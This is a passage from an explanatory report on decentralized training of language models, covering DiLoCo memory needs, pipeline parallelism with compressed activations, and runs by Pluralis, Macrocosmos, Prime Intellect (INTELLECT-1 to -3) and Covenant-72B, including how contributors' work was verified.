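DiLoCo requires each replica to keep two extra things in memory, the shared weights from the start of the round and the momentum total. Each takes 4 bytes per parameter, which brings the full requirement to 24 bytes per parameter. The replica needs them only for the outer step, so it can store them in the computer's ordinary memory the rest of the time. In Streaming DiLoCo, the chips hold them for only one fragment at a time. For a model of 100 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues put the additional chip memory at 2 percent.

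Each chip in a replica can store part of the weights and fetch the rest when it needs them. This works only over very fast connections, because the chips have to collect the weights of every layer again at every step. In the cluster that Wojdyla describes, each chip can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the others in its rack. A home connection of 60 megabits per second is 120,000 times slower. The chips in one replica therefore have to be close together, although different replicas can be on different continents.

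This sets a minimum size for each site in a DiLoCo run, and the minimum rises with the size of the model. A replica of a 405-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of 81 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. That is five times the number at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require an owner to register a cluster. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold the training state of a model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it cannot host a replica of any model in the table, however good its owner's connection.

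## Can small machines train a model that none of them can hold?

A gaming card too small to hold a whole copy of a model can still help train it by holding only a few of its layers. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below, and pipeline parallelism divides this stack among the nodes. Epoch AI points out that small consumer cards can then join a training run without limiting the size of the model.

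With four nodes, one piece of text passes through training like this:

1. Node 1 runs its layers and sends the results, called activations, to node 2. The activations are a list of numbers for each token, thousands of numbers long.
2. Nodes 2 and 3 run their own layers in turn. Node 4 finishes the calculation and compares the predictions with the real text.
3. Node 4 works out how its weights should change. It also sends node 3 a gradient, which shows how the activations it received would have to change to improve the predictions.
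4. Nodes 3, 2 and 1 use the gradients they receive in the same way.

The weights never leave their nodes during this process, but only one of the four nodes works at a time. To keep the others busy, the software splits each batch into microbatches and starts each one before the previous one has finished. Some idle time remains, which engineers call the bubble. With p nodes and m microbatches, each node is idle for (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1) of the time, so four nodes with 12 microbatches are each idle for a fifth of the time.

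Slow links make the waiting much worse. DiLoCo handles slow links by exchanging data rarely, but here a node can't start until its activations arrive, so data has to cross the network for every microbatch. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* gives an example from a 7.5-billion-parameter model that the startup Pluralis worked on. The activations for a text of 4,096 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token and 32 bits per number, come to about 537 megabits. Sending them over a 100-megabit connection takes more than 5 seconds, while an RTX 3090 gaming card needs less than a tenth of a second to run one layer, so the card would spend about 99 percent of its time waiting.

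### Wider layers help

The problem shrinks somewhat as models grow. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, explained why with what they call the square-cube law. A layer's width, d, is the number of values that describe each token. A node sends d numbers per token to the next node, but a layer of the usual shape has about 12d² parameters and performs about 24d² operations per token on the way forward. So communication grows in proportion to the width, and computation in proportion to its square. (The name comes from a simpler case, in which the number of tokens grows along with the width.)

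| Width | Numbers sent per token | Operations per token in one layer | Operations per number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.4 billion | 98,000 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 1.6 billion | 197,000 |
| 12,288 | 12,288 | 3.6 billion | 295,000 |

Ryabinin and colleagues measured how a model's width affects how busy V100 chips stay when joined by 500-megabit links. The chips were busy 32 percent of the time at a width of 4,096 and 82 percent at 12,288, the width of GPT-3. Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly that between continents, reduced these figures to 15 and 60 percent, and compressing the data can't remove that delay.

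A wider layer also needs more memory, which is a problem for small machines. One layer of GPT-3's width has 1.8 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 29 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card unless the optimizer's data is kept in the computer's ordinary memory.

SWARM also deals with machines that fail. Each stage is a group of nodes that hold the same layers. The software sends each microbatch through one node per stage, giving more work to faster nodes and skipping any that don't respond. Every few minutes, nodes from the least busy stage move to the busiest. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this with 32 hours of real data on cloud machines joining and leaving. By the last hour, throughput was 89 percent of the best possible, compared with 45 percent when nodes didn't switch stages.

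The data came from their largest experiment, in which they trained a model for about four weeks on 400 low-power T4 chips that the cloud provider could reclaim at any time. The model learned at a similar rate to a copy trained conventionally on 128 much faster A100s. It had only 1 billion parameters but reused each one in many layers, so it needed as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model.

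### Sending 40 numbers instead of 4,096

SWARM rounded activations to 8 bits, which is far too little compression for a home connection. Activations are harder to compress further than the weight changes sent in DiLoCo. SparseLoCo can leave out a small change to a weight and send it in a later round, but an activation is used only once, and any error in it becomes part of the input to every later layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the paper's tests, the standard compression methods failed when set to a 100-fold reduction.

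The Protocol Models method changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. If points in a room all lie on one flat sheet of glass, anyone who knows where the sheet is can describe each point with two numbers instead of three. Similarly, the method keeps activations with 4,096 coordinates inside a 40-dimensional subspace.

This is possible because each layer adds its result to the activations it received, instead of replacing them. After several layers, a token's activations are therefore a sum:

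x = e + h₁W₁ + h₂W₂ + …

Here e is the token's starting vector, each h is an intermediate result inside a layer, and each W is the weight matrix that produces the layer's output. Every hW is a combination of the rows of W. If training keeps the rows of all these matrices in the same subspace, everything in the sum except e stays there too. Transfers then work as follows:

- Every node stores the same matrix U, whose 40 columns define the subspace, and the same table of starting vectors.
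- The sender subtracts e and computes z = (x − e)U, which is 40 numbers per token.
- The receiver restores the original, x = zUᵀ + e.

The method confines the trainable part of the starting vectors to the subspace, so e only has to cover the fixed part. Gradients travel back in the same compressed form. About every 500 steps, the software shifts the subspace slightly to capture more of the gradient.

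Ramasinghe and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model split among eight GPUs. Over 80-megabit links, it processed 592 tokens per second with compression and 36 without. Over 100-gigabit data center links, it processed 603. They also split an 8-billion-parameter model among 64 GPUs in four regions of the world, with links as slow as 60 megabits per second. With compression, it ran as fast as on GPUs in a single region. Without compression, it was 13 times slower.

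### Does compression damage the model?

Ramasinghe and colleagues call their compression lossless in the sense that the receiver gets exactly what the sender had. The model may still learn less, because so many of its weights have to stay in a small subspace. In their longest test, with 640 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, perplexity was no worse with compression (12.53) than without it (12.61).

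Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, trained models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters on equal numbers of tokens. Even at only 4- to 8-fold compression, subspace networks had a loss 8 to 15 percent higher than uncompressed models. Going by the slope of Charles and colleagues' formula, a 14 percent increase in loss is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of about 14.

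The choice of optimizer may explain part of the disagreement. Ramasinghe and colleagues compared their method with models trained with AdamW, while Janson and colleagues used Muon, a newer optimizer that makes models learn faster. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon makes fuller use of the available dimensions, which leaves less redundancy to compress. Subspace networks may therefore match models trained with AdamW but fall short of those trained with Muon.

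Two methods from 2026 learn the compression instead of imposing it. Janson and colleagues give each boundary between stages its own subspace and adjust it at every step. In one test, a learned subspace kept about 80 percent of the activations' energy (the sum of their squared values), compared with 36 percent for a fixed subspace of the same size. Compressing 8-fold raised the 1-billion-parameter model's loss by only 1.4 to 2 percent, but most home connections would need stronger compression.

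With a further step that raised compression to 16-fold, the loss was still only 2 to 3 percent above the uncompressed model's, but the average score on four benchmarks fell from 44 percent to below 33 percent, close to what guessing would achieve. A small increase in loss is therefore not enough to show that compression has preserved a model's abilities.

Aboudib and colleagues at the startup Macrocosmos compress further. They place a small trainable encoder before each boundary and a decoder after it, and keep a direct path through both so that gradients still flow well. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens with 128-fold compression reached a perplexity of 21.77, against 21.75 without compression. However, they trained the compressed model with Muon and the uncompressed one with AdamW, so Muon's faster learning could be offsetting some of the damage from compression.

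### Pluralis's open runs

Pluralis tested subspace networks in a public training run in September 2025. According to Snewin, 303 participants contributed more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, many of them on connections below 100 megabits per second. Compression cut the time for each transfer from about 5 seconds to 0.05. In just over three weeks, the network trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens, and its loss fell to 2.75, in line with a centralized baseline.

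Training took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule, which one H100 at full speed could perform in 19 days. The model was trained on about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual rule of thumb for efficient training, so it was far from fully trained.

Reliability was a bigger problem than bandwidth. Nodes in the same stage have to average their gradients, and when one left partway through, the others finished with part of the average missing. In some rounds, nodes averaged with only 10 percent of their peers. This happened so often that Pluralis let training continue instead of repeating the failed rounds. As a result, the weights of nodes in the same stage drifted apart, and the software periodically averaged some of them to limit this. SWARM's scheduling also caused delays because it gave new arrivals work first. Slow machines that kept joining and leaving held up the faster ones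 until Pluralis moved new arrivals to the back of the queue.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the database of AI laws of the same name) describes the system that Pluralis built next. In 40 days, it trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on about 500 billion tokens, using 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, 16 times as much as the first run. Contributors supplied 330 nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, and the network kept running as nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same computing power, the system processed 63 percent as many tokens as a centralized H100 system, and the model's loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run.

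Much of the improvement came from relying less on perfect coordination between nodes. Each node now updates its own layers, and nodes in the same stage average a small part of their weights (5 percent, according to Pluralis' *Overview*) every 20 steps while training continues. A node that joins with outdated weights first takes in the others' averages for 400 steps, then trains for another 100 before its work counts. Any node that misses two of its last three averaging rounds shuts itself down.

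The network also depended heavily on Pluralis. Only the company's machines did the averaging, because a contributor who disconnected halfway could have spoiled the round. In a dashboard snapshot from the run, published by Pluralis, the company supplied 92 percent of the computing power. The contributors' 8 percent equaled little more than two H100s. Their share may have been larger at other times, but Avraham and colleagues themselves say that the run was not decentralized.

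Pluralis has since moved on to a larger model. Its *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026 that covered 62 billion tokens. The run tested whether nodes could pass activations directly to each other instead of through coordinating machines.

### A hundred billion parameters

Macrocosmos has tried the largest model so far in which single GPUs at different sites each hold a few layers. In June 2025 it opened a 15-billion-parameter run to anyone. The system collapsed almost immediately, from overload and from attacks by participants. After more than 700 experiments with smaller models, Macrocosmos tried again in 2026 with a much larger model under much easier conditions. Its researcher Steffen Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company rented 48 A100 chips in five US data centers. They formed three replicas of a 100-billion-parameter model, each split into 16 stages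 with one chip per stage. The typical node could upload 856 megabits per second and download 1,322.

The software used the ResBM method to compress activations 64-fold, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. The replicas merged their weights about every 10 steps, as in DiLoCo. About 100 minutes of training alternated with 22 minutes of merging. During the training phases, the system processed about 9,000 tokens per second, roughly 65 percent of the speed Cruz would expect from the same chips in one place.

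Orion-100B was a demonstration run that Macrocosmos stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. Training a model of this size at 20 tokens per parameter would require 2 trillion tokens and take about nine years on these 48 chips. Cruz reports that learning was stable and that the replicas agreed closely, but the run ended too early to tell whether 64-fold compression would hurt the final model. The run shows that a 100-billion-parameter model can train at a reasonable speed when no site holds all of it.

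Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached this size in a different way. In *DiLoCoX*, they trained a 107-billion-parameter model over simulated 1-gigabit links to test a software framework, rather than training it among scattered owners. Each site in their design is a cluster that holds every layer, spread over many GPUs. Activations stay inside the cluster, and only pseudo-gradients cross the slow link.

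Qi and colleagues calculate that three such clusters training a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 1.2 hours to exchange uncompressed pseudo-gradients once, after only 8 minutes of training. DiLoCoX therefore compresses the pseudo-gradients and sends them during the next round, so each update arrives one round late. This made training 357 times faster than ordinary data parallelism over the same links, though data parallelism is a very weak baseline on links that slow. DiLoCoX could help the owners of several medium-sized clusters, but not someone with a single gaming card.

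### Access to ordinary hardware and its price

Splitting the model greatly lowers the cost of joining. According to Cruz, a contributor to Covenant-72B would pay roughly $50 an hour for eight B200 chips, while a contributor to Orion could join with one A100 for $1.25 an hour. A full Orion replica of 16 A100s costs about $20 an hour. Orion's compute costs more per unit, however, since eight B200s have about 3.6 times the computing power of 16 A100s for 2.5 times the price.

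Another advantage is that many machines make up few replicas. Orion's 48 nodes formed only three, which should avoid most of the loss that DiLoCo suffers when replicas multiply. But small machines still have to perform as many operations as large ones would, and on that measure the runs so far have been modest:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis, September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
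| Pluralis-8B, May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP |

Even Pluralis-8B used less than half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had in 2024.

The loss of speed has become tolerable. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B were a little over a third less efficient than a centralized system, but they mostly used well-connected or company-run machines. A network of only home computers would probably do worse.

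Reliability is harder to achieve because a pipeline stops if any stage has no working node left, whereas a DiLoCo replica can carry on alone if the others disappear. In Avraham and colleagues' tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training got worse once fewer than about 85 percent of nodes took part in averaging, and recovered after the software removed the failing ones. Sabotage is a more serious threat, since false activations pass directly into the rest of the model. Pluralis checks that contributors run the right code, but its overview lists defenses against hostile participants as future work.

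The loss of accuracy from compression is the least certain effect. Pluralis-8B is the best evidence that strong compression can work over a long run, but Janson and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained this way would fall behind one trained with a better optimizer. Nobody has yet published a comparison between a large model trained with 100-fold compression and an uncompressed counterpart, both using Muon.

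## What did Prime Intellect's INTELLECT runs show?

Pluralis and Macrocosmos split up their models because their contributors' machines were too small to hold them. Prime Intellect recruited contributors who could each hold a whole model, so it could use DiLoCo much as Google DeepMind had described it. Its founders, Johannes Hagemann and Vincent Weisser, raised their first $5.5 million in April 2024 (Rowe, 2024, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*). By the end of 2025, the company had published technical reports on four projects. OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1 tested training from scratch on scattered machines, INTELLECT-2 tested reinforcement learning on them, and INTELLECT-3 ran in a single cluster.

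### OpenDiLoCo

In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) repeated the main DiLoCo experiment and released their code. They trained a 150-million-parameter model for 88,000 steps with eight replicas that exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for data parallelism using the same compute.

Prime Intellect reproduced the result outside Google, but it took longer to appear. DeepMind's replicas outperformed data parallelism well before the end of training, while Prime Intellect's only matched it at the end. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect this is because DeepMind started from a partly trained model, while they started from scratch. In a run half as long, eight replicas did significantly worse than data parallelism, and the researchers considered four more efficient.

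They also trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters, almost three times the size of DeepMind's largest:

| Method | Compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 11.85 |
| Data parallelism | 4× | 10.52 |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas, exchange every 125 steps | 4× | 10.76 |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas, exchange every 500 steps | 4× | 11.14 |

To test training over real distances, Prime Intellect trained this model on four nodes in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each node had eight H100s, and the links between them carried 127 to 935 megabits per second. The nodes trained independently for about 67.5 minutes, then spent 5 minutes exchanging updates, so communication took only 6.9 percent of the time.

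However, that figure comes from exchanging every 500 steps, which gave the worse model. With exchanges every 125 steps, the nodes would have paused after about every 17 minutes of training. If each exchange still took 5 minutes, communication would have taken about 23 percent of the time. All the nodes were at commercial cloud providers, so the test covered training over long distances but not the problems of relying on strangers' hardware. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that DiLoCo worked well with two or four replicas but needed more work before it could handle larger batches, longer gaps between exchanges or more than eight replicas.

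### INTELLECT-1

Three months later, Prime Intellect began a public run with a 10-billion-parameter model, nine times as large. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says the run lasted from 10 October to 22 November 2024. Thirty contributors supplied the hardware, including companies such as Hugging Face and individuals known only by their usernames. The run extended over five countries on three continents and, at its peak, used 14 nodes with 112 H100s in total.

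Each node was a server with eight H100s, half the size at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would require registration, but far more powerful than a home computer.

The nodes took 100 inner steps between exchanges, which lasted about 38 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues call this a conservative choice, since DiLoCo can go up to 500. They then compressed the pseudo-gradients from 32 bits per value to 8:

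1. For each block of values, the software computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ.
2. It divides the range from μ − 6σ to μ + 6σ into 256 equal buckets.
3. It sends only the number of the bucket that each value falls into, which takes 8 bits because 2^8 = 256.
4. The receiver replaces each number with the average of the values in that bucket and does the adding at full 32-bit precision, so that rounding errors don't build up.

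Exchanging a hundredth as often and sending a quarter as much each time reduced traffic by a factor of 400.

The nodes passed their data around a ring, and links would sometimes become slow for no apparent reason. The software therefore kept measuring the connections and arranged the ring so that its slowest link was as fast as possible. Jaghouar and colleagues measured how much time the nodes lost as the ring grew:

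| Location of the nodes | Median exchange | Time spent computing | Share of the chips' theoretical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange, for comparison | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Some of the global exchanges took twice as long as the median.

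The last column measures how much of the chips' theoretical speed goes into the model's own calculations. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3, so INTELLECT-1 was nearly as efficient by this measure. But Meta had to keep 16,000 H100s synchronized, which is much harder than running eight in one server. The measure also leaves out DiLoCo's main drawback, which is that the model may learn less from each operation.

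The connections were also good, and the fastest links carried between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second. Even after compression, each node had to send almost 20 gigabytes per exchange. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second would need about 41 minutes to send that much, which is longer than the nodes trained between exchanges.

### Nodes that come and go

INTELLECT-1 began with four nodes and grew as contributors joined. Each new node first had to copy the model's current state from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues tried letting the other nodes keep training while it copied, but the new node's loss rose briefly when it joined. Since new nodes arrived only every few days, the team decided to pause the whole run each time instead.

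Every node sent a signal every 2 seconds to show that it was still running, and the software removed any node that was silent for 6 seconds. If a node failed during an exchange, the others repeated the exchange without it. This worked when single nodes failed, but when 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at once, training became unstable, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

The peak of 112 chips therefore overstates what the network delivered. The run's 6 × 10^22 FLOP over 42 days equal the output of about 46 H100s running nonstop at 36 percent of their theoretical speed. The slow start and the pauses explain part of the difference.

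### How good was the model?

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with centrally trained models of similar size on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a text) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
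| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| MPT-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 26.8 | 77.4 | 46.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |

The two original LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023, are the best comparison because they trained on the same number of tokens as INTELLECT-1. A 10-billion-parameter LLaMA model would probably have scored about halfway between them, at roughly 41, 80 and 53 on the three tests. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on all three, and on HellaSwag it scored below even the smaller LLaMA model.

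It's unclear how much of this is due to decentralized training. The models learned from different data, and more than half of INTELLECT-1's came from web pages selected for educational value, which may have helped it more with exam questions than with everyday text. Nobody trained the same model on the same data in one place for comparison, although Prime Intellect had done this for its small OpenDiLoCo models.

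Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single capability score, on which INTELLECT-1 would get about 98. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute, has a similar score. This suggests that distributing the training run reduced capability modestly, though a single pair of models with very different designs isn't strong evidence.

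Prime Intellect and its partners then fine-tuned the model into a chat version, which scored 49.9 on MMLU. This improvement has little to do with decentralized training, because part of the fine-tuning used outputs from Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

For its next model, Prime Intellect left pretraining to others. It took QwQ-32B, a finished 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried to improve its mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program scores its answers, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a run in which contributors' machines wrote the answers and a central cluster did the learning. One round went like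 this:

1. The central cluster sent out its latest weights through a set of relay servers.
2. Contributors' machines used them to write 16 answers to each of 256 problems.
3. Validators run by the project checked that the contributors had done the work properly.
4. The central cluster compared the score of each answer with the average for the same problem and updated the weights.

Each answer scored 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, with a small deduction for missing a requested length. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct. Ignoring the deduction, the average score is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every score equals the average and gives training nothing to work with, so the software discards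 them and requests more.

Discarding answers is one reason that generating them makes up so much of the work. In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took about four times as much compute as updating the weights. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of the compute to grow as models attempt harder problems, because more of the answers will be useless for training.

Writing answers requires very little communication. Contributors' machines download the weights once per round and upload text, and they never have to exchange anything with each other. Even a 10,000-token answer is only tens of kilobytes. Writing answers also takes much less memory than training. A machine that only runs a 32-billion-parameter model can store it at 2 bytes per parameter, or 64 gigabytes, while training it takes about 512 gigabytes. Four gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each could hold the 64 gigabytes.

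Downloading the weights still takes time, so the training is asynchronous. While the newest weights are on their way, the central cluster learns from answers written by a version at least two rounds old. Delay is a bigger problem for DiLoCo, because a late pseudo-gradient is a correction to weights that have since changed. In reinforcement learning, a late answer is still either right or wrong, and the central cluster can use its current weights to work out how to learn from it. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that it learned just as well from answers up to four rounds old.

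In the actual run, sending out the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. In the experiment with shorter answers, enough checked answers for the next round were ready 22 minutes later. The central cluster also needed 22 minutes for its part of the round, so it was hardly ever idle. A contributor with a 100-megabit connection would have needed about 83 minutes for the download, almost four times as long as the cluster's part of the round. Judging by the small test, even that connection might have been barely usable.

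Only the writing of answers was decentralized. The trusted cluster performed every weight update, and the servers that assigned tasks and tracked the nodes were also centralized. Jaghouar and colleagues list this as a limitation because a failure at one of these points could stop everything. An authority that wanted to stop the run could have used the same weakness.

### Checking strangers' work

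INTELLECT-2 was a permissionless run, so Prime Intellect had to expect some contributors to do less work than required, for instance by using a smaller, cheaper model. Its main defense was TOPLOC. While a contributor's machine generates an answer, TOPLOC records a compact fingerprint of the model's activations every 32 tokens. A validator later runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprints.

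This works because checking is up to 100 times faster than writing. A model has to write its tokens one after another, but it can read a finished text all at once. Validators can also check a random sample of answers, and contributors don't know which ones will be in it. The fingerprints allow for small differences between types of chips but show when someone has used another model or rounded the weights more coarsely. Recording them slowed the contributors' machines by only about 1 percent.

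Other checks dealt with particular ways of cheating:

- A contributor could save work by ending answers early. The validators therefore accepted an answer only if it had reached the maximum length or if the model had given at least a 10 percent probability to stopping there.
- A contributor could let a small model write the answer and use the real one only for the fingerprints. The text would then contain too many words that the real model considered unlikely.
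- A contributor could pick easy problems. A formula based on the node's address and the current round decided which problems each node received.

Anyone who failed a check was penalized and removed from the run. Pretraining is harder to check this way. To recompute a pseudo-gradient from INTELLECT-1, a validator would have had to repeat the contributor's 38 minutes of training.

INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes, according to Epoch AI. In their report, Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors by name, and two of those usernames appear to belong to co-authors. There were evidently far fewer owners than nodes.

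### Did INTELLECT-2 beat its base model?

After two weeks of experiments, the improvement was small:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the largest gain in the table is less than one question. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller models repeatedly on such tests, changing only the random seed. The scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points, so a gain of less than one question means little. According to Kryś and colleagues, this benchmarking also suggests that INTELLECT-2 does somewhat worse than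 QwQ-32B.

This poor result may have little to do with decentralization. Kryś and colleagues leave the cause open. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many gains from reinforcement learning disappeared under careful testing, including gains in models unconnected to decentralized training. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, which left little room for further gains. They also had trouble with the training recipe. Large models tended to become unstable and eventually collapse, and INTELLECT-2 never properly learned to keep to a requested answer length, which was one of the two goals of its training.

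INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that strangers' machines can do most of the computation in a reinforcement learning run and that a coordinator can check their work with little computation. But nobody has convincingly shown that the run improved the strong model it started from, so it is not evidence that such a network can make a strong model stronger.

### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

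Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, was much better, and the company trained it in the ordinary way, on a single cluster for two months (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The company started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai that has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. The cluster had 512 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, which is over four times as many chips as INTELLECT-1 had at its peak. The connections inside the cluster ran at 400 gigabits per second, at least 100 times faster than INTELLECT-1's.

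INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model on all six benchmarks in the report. For example, it scored 90.8 against 84.6 on AIME 2024 and 69.3 against 61.5 on LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning was only part of the reason, since Senghaas and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a large collection of worked solutions, many of them generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

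The INTELLECT-3 technical report doesn't explain why Prime Intellect used a single cluster. The first stage, fine-tuning, would have been hard to distribute across sites because it spread eight copies of the model over all 512 chips and kept them synchronized. The reinforcement learning stage would have been easier to distribute, because 44 of its 60 servers only generated answers and worked independently of each other, much like the contributors to INTELLECT-2.

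A rough calculation suggests that this stage could have run over the internet, but less efficiently. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 212 gigabytes. Sending them out at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved would take about 48 minutes, while a round of INTELLECT-3's training took 25. The answers would therefore have come from weights a few rounds old, which is within the eight-round delay the team accepted. But the team also relied on updating the weights on the answering machines as soon as new ones were ready, even while those machines were still working. Without this, each round took more than twice as long. Contributors would also have needed machines with well over 200 gigabytes of memory, or a way to split the model among several machines.

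Epoch AI considers the run a step toward larger decentralized ones, because the same software could be used for both. INTELLECT-3 also relied on some decentralized work, since its programming exercises drew heavily on SYNTHETIC-2, a data set that Prime Intellect had produced on scattered machines.

Still, the choice is evidence about costs. In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues wrote that startups in this field aimed to match o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, by the end of the year. Prime Intellect used a cluster for its most serious attempt at a competitive model, even though it had more experience with scattered hardware than almost anyone. Apparently, someone who can pay for 512 chips in one building has little reason to scatter them. We can't infer much from this about people who can't get such a cluster or aren't allowed to have one.

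### Prime Intellect's later direction

The company has since moved further from its original idea. In July 2026 it raised another $130 million from investors including Nvidia's venture arm, according to Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. The "stack" in the title is a set of tools for businesses and researchers to adapt AI models to their own needs. The conference listing for *Local Models* (Abdallah, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) mentions a platform for reinforcement learning, evaluations, secure environments for running code and a marketplace for GPU time. In June 2026, Prime Intellect also joined an Nvidia-led coalition to develop open models.

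Prime Intellect's most prominent product that autumn was Prime Agent, a program that directs AI models in writing software. Thomas, Müller and Karten report in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (2026) that users had downloaded it more than 300,000 times by October. The company had just used Prime Agent to rewrite Prime Agent's own code, running over 2,000 AI agents for two weeks. The agents ran on the company's own hosted services and used a model from Z.ai's GLM series.

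Prime Intellect does not appear to have announced another decentralized training run since INTELLECT-2. INTELLECT-1 is still the largest model it has pretrained on machines in separate locations. Other organizations carried out the larger decentralized runs that followed, such as Covenant-72B.

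## What have open networks of contributors trained?

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, and anyone with suitable hardware could join the run without approval. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest collaborative pretraining run over the internet, in both model size and compute. (Orion-100B later had more parameters, but it stopped after 1.1 billion tokens.)

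The startup Covenant AI organized the run through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for AI-related work in its own token, TAO. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, co-founded Bittensor in 2019, and its tokens had a market value of $2.7 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Bittensor consists of many separate projects called subnets, and Covenant AI trained its model on Subnet 3.

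### How the run worked

The run started on 12 September 2025, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report. Each node held a complete replica of the model on at least eight B200 chips. One round went like this:

1. Each node trained alone for 30 inner steps, in a fixed window of 20 minutes.
2. It compressed its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo and uploaded the result to its own storage space at the cloud company Cloudflare.
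3. A validator, which is a participant that scores the others' work, selected up to 20 of the best contributions.
4. Every node downloaded the selected contributions, averaged them and updated its replica.

The steps after each training window took 70 seconds on average, so the nodes spent about 94.5 percent of their time computing. The figure for INTELLECT-1, which trained a much smaller model, was about 82 percent.

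Lidin and colleagues say that each node was limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but this doesn't fit their other figures. A compressed pseudo-gradient is about 2 gigabytes. At those speeds, a node would have needed more than 2 minutes to upload its own and about 10 minutes to download 19 others, and would have spent only about 62 percent of its time computing. The reported 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times as large. In that case, the contributors had connections of several gigabits per second.

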